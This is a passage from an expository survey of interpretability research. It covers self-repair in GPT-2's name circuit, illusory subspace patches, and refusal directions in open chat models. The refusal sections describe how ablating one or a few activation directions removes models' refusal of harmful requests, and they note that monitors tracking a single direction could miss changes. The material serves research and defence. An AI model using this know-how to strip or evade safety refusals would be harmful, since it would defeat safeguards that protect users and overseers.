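If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with about the same margin. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, such as all the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire original margin. Wang and colleagues reported this failure and could not explain most of these sets.

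The circuit did help in constructing prompts that confuse the model. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses makes both names occur twice, so "John" is no longer the only repeated name. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

### Heads that make up for missing heads

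Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any other heads that did the same job. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now contributed the name. The team selected the eight heads with the largest influence on the output after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the other four behaved differently, such as by attending equally to both names.

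The name movers might have seemed unimportant if heads had been judged by ablation alone. Path patching identified them because it can measure a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the output. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes any resulting changes in later parts of the model.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. But when they ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the attention block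 in layer 20 contributed more.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes one logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3. This compensation happens within a single run, so it involves no learning, unlike an animal's recovery from a brain lesion.

Compensation does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors robustness. The Chinchilla model showed compensation even though it was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout produced the backups in GPT-2, and it may still have contributed to them.

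Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models, mostly on about a million tokens of ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of the loss that fails to appear:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

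For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated when the head was ablated (self-repair), but the amount varied widely. The model could compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all for losing the same head on another. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the model predicted the next token better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect hardly predicted the result of ablation. So no single correction factor can convert an ablation result into a head's true contribution.

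### Compensation without a backup

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms, and neither needs a spare part that waits for a failure. The first is normalization. Before the final matrix computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the vector. S then becomes smaller, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains. If S′ is the value after ablation, then:

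change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.50, even though the output of every other head and neuron is the same. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication because the share restored is so unstable that they had to cap it at 0% and 100% for each token.

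The second mechanism, anti-erasure, occurs because some neurons in late MLP blocks partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the layer restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But in another model, different prompts involved different neurons.

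The kind of compensation matters for localization. With anti-erasure, the small effect of ablation is arguably correct, because the head and the response it triggers together add only 0.3 in the intact model. Ablation understates the head's role when there is a true backup, because the head was supplying the full amount.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a counterweight that was active all along. A single ablation can't distinguish the two, so they varied the strength of the intervention. Four instruction-tuned models judged whether statements were true, and in each, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a dose λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 substitutes the value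 from the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. A part that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, which have a negative γ. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

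This is good evidence that many apparent backups respond gradually, but it doesn't show that all compensation works this way. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 candidates because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 did not fit this pattern. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, so the amount it explains seems to depend heavily on the setting.

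*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides compensation in GPT-2 XL into normalization, the release of known suppression heads, and everything else. After ten heads were ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from heads and MLP layers outside the known suppression heads. These components could be backups or unrecognized suppressors, because the total doesn't show how each one responds. Compensation also occurred in another model when the researchers stored some heads' weights at very low precision, which degrades the heads without deleting them, so it is not just an artifact of setting activations to zero.

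### Removing the backups as well

Comparing direct and total effects shows that compensation has occurred, and joint ablation can show which parts provided it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

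They turned this into a search method. For each remaining head u, they measure how much removing it changes the output in the intact model, and again after removing a chosen set S:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

A head that already mattered scores near zero if its effect stays the same, while a dormant backup scores high, as unit *b* does in the three-unit network after *a* is removed. The method needs only two tests per head, so it avoids testing every combination.

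Gong and colleagues scored such rankings by the probability that a known backup ranks above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.94. Ranking heads by ablating each one alone in the intact model scored 0.60, and the best of the other rankings based on the intact model scored 0.67. As a control, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing those sets instead of the name movers lowered the method's score to 0.40, so its result depends on removing the name movers and not on damage in general.

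Removing the name movers while holding the apparent compensating heads at their outputs from the intact run made the margin fall sharply, which is evidence that these heads compensate. Adding them to the incomplete circuit roughly halved a measure of its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

The method needs a researcher to name the first set of heads, so it can't discover a circuit on its own. Its agreement with the known backups is also slightly less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues had identified those backups by a similar procedure, ranking heads by their influence after removing the name movers, and a simple measure of how much each head's direct effect changed did even better, at 0.97.

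Rushing and Nanda think compensation is generally a limited threat to circuit research, because researchers mostly need to know which heads belong in the circuit. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually still rank near the top even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance. This seems right for ordinary text, where compensation is usually partial. But on a narrow task like name completion, where removing all three name movers left 95% of the margin, a researcher relying on ablation alone could easily have missed them.

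### Patching a direction that the model does not use

The opposite error is to credit a part that plays no role in the behavior. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Coordinate *u* is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but no later part reads it. Coordinate *d* drives the output but is 0 on every input. The first kind of input gives the activation (1, 0) and the second gives (−1, 0). A researcher now patches from the first into the second:

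| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| *u* alone | (1, 0) | no |
| *d* alone | (−1, 0) | no |
| both coordinates | (1, 0) | no |
| the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | yes |

The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 onto the diagonal. The patch multiplies the difference, √2, by the direction (1, 1)/√2 and adds the result, (1, 1), to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The difference in *u* has now changed *d*, so it affects the output for the first time. Copying whole activations between ordinary runs cannot do this, because *d* is 0 in all of them.

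An optimizer that searches for an effective direction is likely to find such a combination. Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in the name circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers read this signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

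Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which optimizes a direction so that patching it changes the output as if the names had swapped places. They ran it once on the neurons of this MLP block and once on the residual stream after it. The table gives the share of the margin that each patch removed and how often the model's answer flipped. A share above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

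| What they patched | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its unreadable part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

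The MLP block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are unreadable, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Patching the direction in the MLP block removed nearly half of the margin, but most of this effect depended on the direction's unreadable part, which can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The two-coordinate example has the same pattern.

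The residual stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect after the part that the name movers don't read was removed. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Subspace patching can therefore find a signal the model uses, and the residual stream is a safer place to look because everything the model computes at that position has to pass through it.

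The best evidence against the MLP direction is a further control in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in it, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show that training put the position signal in the block.

They found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction in one MLP block could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but patching the whole block had a negligible effect. They also showed that a ROME edit often has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the unreadable part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at layers where tracing shows little effect. The edit may activate an idle pathway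 there instead of overwriting a stored fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for illusions would also reject directions that everyone considers genuine. They use an example from Makelov and colleagues, a network with three hidden units. For input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The first unit does not affect the output, the second is 0 for every input, and the third carries the signal.

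Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches from a run in which x is 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction faithful and the second illusory. Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the faithful direction. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

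But this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a unit vector. After rescaling, the same readable part gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes because its readable part lies along the same line, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can fail, but not for the reason they give. In GPT-2, the position signal mostly bypasses the MLP block, so the readable part of the direction is nearly inactive, which the test can detect.

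They also argue, more broadly, that a network has no privileged set of coordinates. The same three units could be described as computing x − x + x, three copies of the input, two of which cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates in this example swaps the roles of the illusory and faithful directions. They answer that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream that runs past it. The disagreement seems to depend on whether such mixing is acceptable. If any description of the computation will do, the direction in the MLP block may be part of a valid one. But anyone who claims that the MLP block carries the position signal is treating the block as a separate part, so it matters that the signal normally bypasses it.

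Wu and colleagues also think a patch that flips 4.2% of answers looks like a failure to find anything, since the model does the task with about 92% accuracy. The other measure, the share of the margin that a patch removes, can mislead when the margin is tiny. For example, a patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about 50% of the margin but changes no answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the margin by almost half is important even if it rarely flips an answer alone. Both measures are worth reporting, because a researcher who looked only at flipped answers would have rejected the MLP direction without further testing.

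Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the factual experiments was optimized on a single pair of facts and might not work for any others. The objection is reasonable but doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested directions on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search in the name circuit and confirmed that the position signal appears mainly in layer 8. Patching a direction in the residual stream there flipped about 70% of answers, but patching a direction in any single head of that layer flipped none. Patching the layer's two S-inhibition heads together flipped fewer than 20%, and approaching the full effect required many more heads. The signal seems to be less concentrated than the list of 26 heads suggests.

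### Activations that no input produces

Both the illusion and part of self-repair arise because interventions create activations that the model never produces by itself. In the two-coordinate example, no input gives (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such activations are common across a wide range of intervention methods, and distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones. In the example, changing *u* alone would be harmless, however unusual its value, because no later layer uses it, but changing *d* activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The effect of a change on later layers therefore matters as well as how far the activation has moved from its normal range.

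The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. On synthetic tasks, this penalty made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. For ablations, Rushing and Nanda suggest simpler precautions, which are to avoid zeroing, hold the normalization factor at its original value, or patch individual paths instead of whole components. For one head they examined, zero ablation reduced the normalization factor on every token they measured, while substituting the head's output from other text reduced it on 91% of tokens.

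The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

### More than one circuit

Different methods can also produce different circuits because some of them approximate. Patching every component separately takes a run for each one, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If δ is the change in an activation and g is the gradient of the output measure, the estimate is g·δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of its error to the way later layers bend the effect away from a straight line. They add the next term of the expansion:

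estimate = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this bending. Applying the correction in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B and recovered more of the known heads in the name circuit. Some disagreements between published circuits may therefore come from numerical errors, which researchers can remove by patching the doubtful components directly.

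Better estimates won't help if several circuits really fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, and found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behavior without error. A single circuit also had several interpretations, and a single algorithm could match several subspaces perfectly. In such cases, a perfect score shows that an explanation is adequate, but not that it is the only one.

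*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also reports alternative circuits in real language models. They were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so a circuit found on prompts with clear answers is somewhat more likely to be the only one.

A name-completion circuit can closely match the full model's output and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push the right name down. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Removing random sets of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but a search for the sets that made each circuit differ most from the model found similarly large gaps for both.

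## Refusal: removing and adding a single direction

An ablation can make a part look dispensable because the model has a backup for it, and steering can activate a pathway that the model never uses on its own. A claim supported by both methods should therefore be safer than one supported by only one of them. The best-known claim of this kind concerns refusal, which developers train into chat models so that they decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the model refuse even harmless ones.

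Removing and adding the direction seemed to prove that it was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The direction seemed to be used, unlike *c* in the three-unit network, and to have no backup, unlike *a*. Arditi and colleagues reported that removing it hardly affected the models' other abilities, so it also seemed selective.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Removing a direction of this kind from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. They then searched for a direction that also controlled refusal but disturbed harmless answers less. Removing that one lowered the score only to 56.7, so at least part of the original drop came from the particular direction and not from the loss of refusal. The search also showed that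 the original direction was not the only one that controlled refusal.

Both tests are on the intervention rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. They show that the direction controls refusal, but not whether other directions also control it or whether the direction represents refusal.

### Many directions can pass both tests

Suppose a model refuses whenever two quantities, *p* and *q*, add up to at least 2. Both are 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The table shows what happens when an experimenter removes various directions or adds two units of them.

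| Direction | Sum on harmful requests after removal | Sum on harmless requests after addition | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 | 2 | yes |
| *q* | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Halfway between *p* and *q* | 0 | 2.8 | yes |
| *p* minus *q* | 2 | 0 | no |

Every other direction between *p* and *q* passes too. The model therefore has infinitely many "refusal directions", including two at right angles, although whether it refuses depends on a single sum.

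Wollschläger and colleagues found the same kind of region in real models. They call it a concept cone. If b₁ to b_N are orthogonal unit vectors, the cone consists of all their combinations with non-negative weights:

cone = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0}

The directions between *p* and *q* form a two-dimensional cone. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones with more dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. But as the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B the results worsened markedly beyond four dimensions.

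Do these directions belong to separate mechanisms? It is tempting to infer this from the fact that the basis vectors are orthogonal. If *r* and *v* are orthogonal unit vectors, removing *v* from an activation *x* leaves its component along *r* unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

But this holds only at the place where the experimenter removes *v*. Later layers read the whole vector and can use its component along one direction to change its component along another. Suppose *x* has a component of 2 along *v* and 1 along *r*, and a later neuron reads the component along *v* and adds half of it along *r*. Normally the component along *r* rises to 2. If the experimenter removes *v* first, the neuron adds nothing and the component along *r* stays at 1.

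Wollschläger and colleagues observed such interactions. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the original one, and removing either of them weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions *u* and *v* meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, u) = cos(x_without v, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x_without u, v)

Here x_without v is the activation when the experimenter removes *v* throughout a run, and the cosine measures how closely an activation aligns with a direction. Removing one direction must not change how closely activations align with the other, even in later layers.

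Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions per model that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed refusal further, though each addition had a smaller effect. Removing several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, did not suppress refusal further. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

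That may be right, but a single decision rule that adds *p* and *q* could produce the same pattern, even if the two are independent of each other. If a flagrantly harmful request sets each to 3, removing *p* leaves a sum of 3 and the model still refuses. Removing both leaves 0, and the model no longer refuses.

The controls also leave some doubt about whether the model normally uses these directions. The directions all worked better than random vectors, but nobody had optimized the random vectors, and even random vectors can sometimes reverse the effects of a lesion. A stricter control would repeat the search after randomizing part of the network, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP block in GPT-2. However, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changes in a prompt's wording can weaken one of the independent directions, so the input affects that direction, unlike *c*. They also acknowledge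 that they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern things the model can't do, two concern requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous, and one concerns harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, they computed a direction from the average difference between its prompts and ordinary ones.

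In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, to −0.06, between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sampling error can't explain such differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had an average similarity above 0.97.

The table gives Gemma's results for eight of the kinds. The third column shows the effect of removing one safety-derived direction. Before Joad and colleagues removed it, the model refused all 47 test requests of each kind. For the last column, they steered the model along each kind's own direction on harmful requests and classified the reasons it gave for refusing.

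| Kind of request | Similarity to general safety direction | Still refused after removal | Most common reason under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 11% | harm or ethics (100%) |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% | harm or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | harm or ethics (72%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | harm or ethics (100%) |
| Too ambiguous to answer | 0.31 | 45% | inability (92%) |
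| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% | inability (100%) |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% | inability (100%) |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 34% | unclear request (76%) |

Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds but left a third to almost half of refusals on other grounds. Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model also kept refusing many of the non-safety requests. These two models' results are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose the test requests based on what Gemma refused.

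Steering produced more uniform results. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the unmodified model refused half of each group. Under strong steering along any of the eleven directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of both groups. They describe this as a single control knob, where the choice of direction affects how the model refuses but hardly affects whether it refuses. For example, when they steered Gemma along the direction for incomplete requests and asked it how to steal money from an old lady, it answered that it didn't understand. In the other two models, the reasons given for refusing matched the direction less closely.

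The "single knob" interpretation is uncertain because a model that refuses almost everything will have the same refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests whichever direction is used. At a lower steering strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests, depending on the direction, but 38% to 82% of harmless ones. Some directions may have had stronger effects than others, and refusal rates for harmful requests were already close to 100%, so these figures can't show whether all eleven directions follow the same trade-off. In the Qwen model, strong steering along the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on the refusal rate.

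Unlike the original evidence, Joad and colleagues' other ablation results indicate that a direction can be enough to cause refusal without being needed for it. They removed each of the eleven directions from Gemma, one at a time, and tested the model on a mixture of requests it normally refused. No single removal changed more than 14% of the refusals, even though adding any of the same directions produced refusal in almost every case. The maximum was about 39% in Llama, while in Qwen, removing any one of three directions changed roughly half of the refusals or more. Removing the safety direction in the table had a much larger effect, so it was apparently not one of the eleven.

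They also report that removing one direction computed from all eleven kinds together changed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model, and take this as evidence of a shared core. But their detailed tables give averages of 46% or less for that mixture, and the reported figures match those for other selections of prompts.

Sparse autoencoders provide the stronger evidence for a shared core. In each of three Gemma layers, nearly 900 of the 1,000 features most associated with refusal were the same for all eleven kinds. The overlap may be somewhat inflated because most of the kinds were compared against the same harmless prompts.

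A model can also refuse because someone tells it to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, instructed two models to decline every request, including harmless ones. Removing directions derived from safety refusals did little to stop these instructed refusals. They then derived up to five directions from the instructed refusals themselves, but when they removed all five, Llama-3.1-8B still refused and Qwen2.5-3B became incoherent. They computed the safety directions from different requests, but the instructed-refusal directions from different answers to the same request. The failure may therefore reflect how they looked for the directions as well as how the models represent refusal.

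One explanation for these results is that the original direction represents harmfulness more than refusal. Researchers found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. A signal meaning "this request is harmful" would pass both tests, because removing it would remove a cause of refusal, and adding it to a request for a cake recipe would introduce one. If this explanation is right, removing the direction should not affect refusals that have other causes, and adding it should produce refusals on ethical grounds. Both happened in Gemma. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues also reported in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The explanation remains an interpretation, because both a cause of refusal and the decision to refuse would pass the usual pair of tests.

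### The same removal in different models

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a refusal direction from three models and also measured moral judgment on 48 forced-choice scenarios.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Correct moral judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
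| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, the removal eliminated refusal and changed moral judgment no more than chance would explain. In Llama, it left some refusal in place and also reduced accuracy on moral judgment. Removing random directions of matching size left that accuracy at about 74.7%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson removed only half of the refusal direction, moral judgment accuracy fell by 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%.

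Activation patching suggests that Llama's refusals depend on broader moral information, which would explain why an edit aimed at refusal also disturbs moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched harmful and harmless requests, then copied only the part that encodes moral content. At the same layer in both models, this part reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal in Llama but only 43% in OLMo. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the OLMo result rests on a few dozen pairs of requests.

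GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, fits the single-direction account least well. Reblitz-Richardson tested three directions on refusals not used to compute them, and counted a refusal as removed only if the model's answer was still coherent. The first direction, from the end of the prompt, removed 4% of refusals. The second, from the end of the written reasoning, removed none. The third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Without the coherence check, the 88% would have looked like strong evidence for a single refusal direction.

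Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model. The experiment shows this only for three directions, and the original method can miss effective directions that an optimized search finds. Still, the model's decision whether to refuse may well be spread over its reasoning. In small samples, inserting a different argument into that reasoning could turn compliance into refusal or the reverse.

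Even in OLMo, the result depends on how the direction is removed. The removal in the table changed the model's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the same direction from the activations after a single layer, the number of refusals among 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in coherent text, while removing any of five random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction clearly matters to refusal in OLMo, but the second method alone would not have shown that it is necessary.

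### A control point that is not unique

The original claim has a good defense. In the example with *p* and *q*, whether the model refuses depends on one sum, no matter how many directions can change it. A low-dimensional quantity can control a behavior even if experimenters can change that quantity in several ways.

A large distance between two effective directions is also weak evidence against either one. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports an intervention that controlled refusal without using the known refusal direction and moved activations far from it. Two versions of the method ended in different places within the same layer of the same model. Control therefore doesn't require the known direction. But the layer had 3,584 dimensions, where the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so almost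 any new solution would be nearly orthogonal to the old one, whether or not the old one was sufficient.

A better test is to compare the effect of several directions with that of one. Wang and colleagues define a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Adding the directions must induce the behavior, removing them must suppress it, and further directions must bring little improvement. Like Reblitz-Richardson, they count only coherent answers as successes. By this measure, safety refusal was one-dimensional in both of their models. Two, three or five directions worked little better than one, and in Qwen, removing three or more began to make the answers incoherent.

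They also report that different directions worked about equally well. The evidence is good in Qwen, where three ways of computing a direction all worked. In Llama, only two did, and these two tend to give nearly the same direction when the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is large, so the Llama result is compatible with a single effective direction.

This evidence supports the claim that one direction is enough to control safety refusals in many chat models. That is sufficient reason to worry that a small edit could disable a model's safeguards. Whether other directions also control refusals matters more for monitoring, because a monitor that tracks only the original direction could miss a change along another one.

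A single direction that controls a behavior may still depend on much of the network. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo contributes specifically to the refusal direction. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the total, and the top 67 heads together supplied 80%. The MLP blocks, which this ranking leaves out, supplied 38% of everything written along the direction. Refusal in OLMo is therefore localized to one direction but distributed across many heads.

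## Language and reasoning skills: selective damage in large models

The refusal experiments mostly measured one behavior at a time. To show that a model handles two skills in different places, researchers need a double dissociation, like the one between the memory patients H.M. and K.F. Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that either place is dedicated to its skill, as the lesion experiments on a microprocessor showed.

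In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to look for language areas in language models. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer, which compares brain activity on two kinds of input, such as words and nonwords. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to pick the model units that respond most selectively to language. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlKhamissi and colleagues showed these units play a causal role in language tasks, but got mixed results when they extended the method to reasoning.

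### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer, whereas a localizer selects units by what they respond to. They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different network in the human brain. The language tasks include choosing between singular and plural verbs, and the formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. A typical physical task is to predict whether an object will float, and a typical social task is to identify how someone feels after winning a competition.

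Every problem has two versions with different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron pushes the model toward the right answer, and kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with a positive effect. That gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

They then tested these neurons on a different task. For example, they might select neurons for multiplication and test them on subtraction. The model reads "132 - 129 =", but the selected neurons are set to the values they would have had for "130 - 129 =". If subtraction also relies on these neurons, the model should become more likely to give the wrong answer. Han and colleagues did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when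 they came from different domains.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks outside the domain | Neurons from other domains, tasks in this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Language shows the clearest double dissociation from the other skills, since damaging the language neurons hardly affected reasoning and damaging the reasoning neurons hardly affected language. For social reasoning, neither comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146), so the evidence for a separate set of social neurons is weak.

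The overall average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs because it has the most tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

The intervention also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, in addition to removing the neurons' contribution. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, performance fell by 6.2 points instead of 32.9 within formal reasoning, and by 1.5 instead of 5.6 within social reasoning. The neurons therefore carry information that can change the answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

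Swapping values can't detect a neuron that does the same work on both versions of a problem. Zeroing can detect such neurons, and the losses across domains still stayed at or below 1.3 points, so a failure to detect these neurons doesn't explain the small losses.

### What the grouping and the choice of neurons leave open

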